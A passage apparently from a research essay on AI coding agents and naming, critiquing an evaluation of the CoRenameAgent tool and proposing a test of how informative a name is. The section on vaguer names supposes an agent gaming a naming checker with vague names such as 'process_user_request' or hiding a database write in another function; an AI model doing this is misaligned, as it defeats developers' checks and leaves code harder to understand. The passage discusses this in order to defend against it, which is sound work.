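The comparison favours CoRenameAgent because only it received feedback. A program that knew the right answers stood in for the developer and accepted or rejected each suggestion. On a smaller set of tasks, CoRenameAgent had a precision of 11% without feedback. Feedback raised this to 20%, and using the rejections to refine the pattern raised it to 47%. Much of the advantage over Codex may therefore come from the feedback, which might have improved Codex too.

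In a separate trial, 20 graduate students used CoRenameAgent on their own projects for a week. They accepted 91% of its suggestions, made 1,306 renames and estimated that they saved half an hour each time. The acceptance rate is surprisingly high for a tool with a precision of 45% in the main test. The students' projects may have been simpler, or some of the renames counted as wrong in the test may have been reasonable ones that the original developers had not made. The students may also have accepted suggestions too easily.

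The tool makes names consistent but does not check whether they are accurate. The condition about public methods protects outside callers, but it also preserves the old names where people rely on them most. In Flink, for example, the public method `getAllJoinHints` kept its name while the code around it switched to "query hints".

### Will agents write vaguer names to pass the check?

An agent can pass a checker that looks for false names by making the names vaguer. If the checker flags `get_user`, the agent could change the name to `process_user_request`, which is longer, sounds professional and is too vague to be false. Models already tend to choose long names, and in Etgar and colleagues' experiment people understood functions with long, vague names worst of all. An agent that keeps renaming things until they pass the checker could add many such names to a project.

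Banning words such as "process", "handle" and "manage" would stop the most obvious vague names. But it would also block `process_payment`, which may be the normal term in a shop's software, and an agent could still use another vague verb.

A better reply is to test how much a name tells its reader. The checker could show a fresh model only the name and four descriptions, one of them correct:

- looks up a user and returns nothing if there is none;
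- looks up a user and creates one if there is none;
- updates a user's details;
- deletes a user.

With `find_or_create_user`, the model should choose the second description almost every time. With `process_user_request`, it can do little better than the 25% accuracy of random guessing. With `get_user`, it would probably choose the first and be wrong. A name would have to pass both this test and the check for contradictions, so an agent could no longer gain by choosing vague names. The wrong descriptions need to be close to the right one, or even a poor name will pass.

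The same test can discourage padding. If the model does just as well after the checker removes a word from the name, the word may be unnecessary. If a name needs six or seven words to be accurate, the function may be doing too much, in which case the agent should split it.

An agent could also keep the name `get_user` and get past the custom script by moving the database write into another function, but a test that counts database records would still fail.
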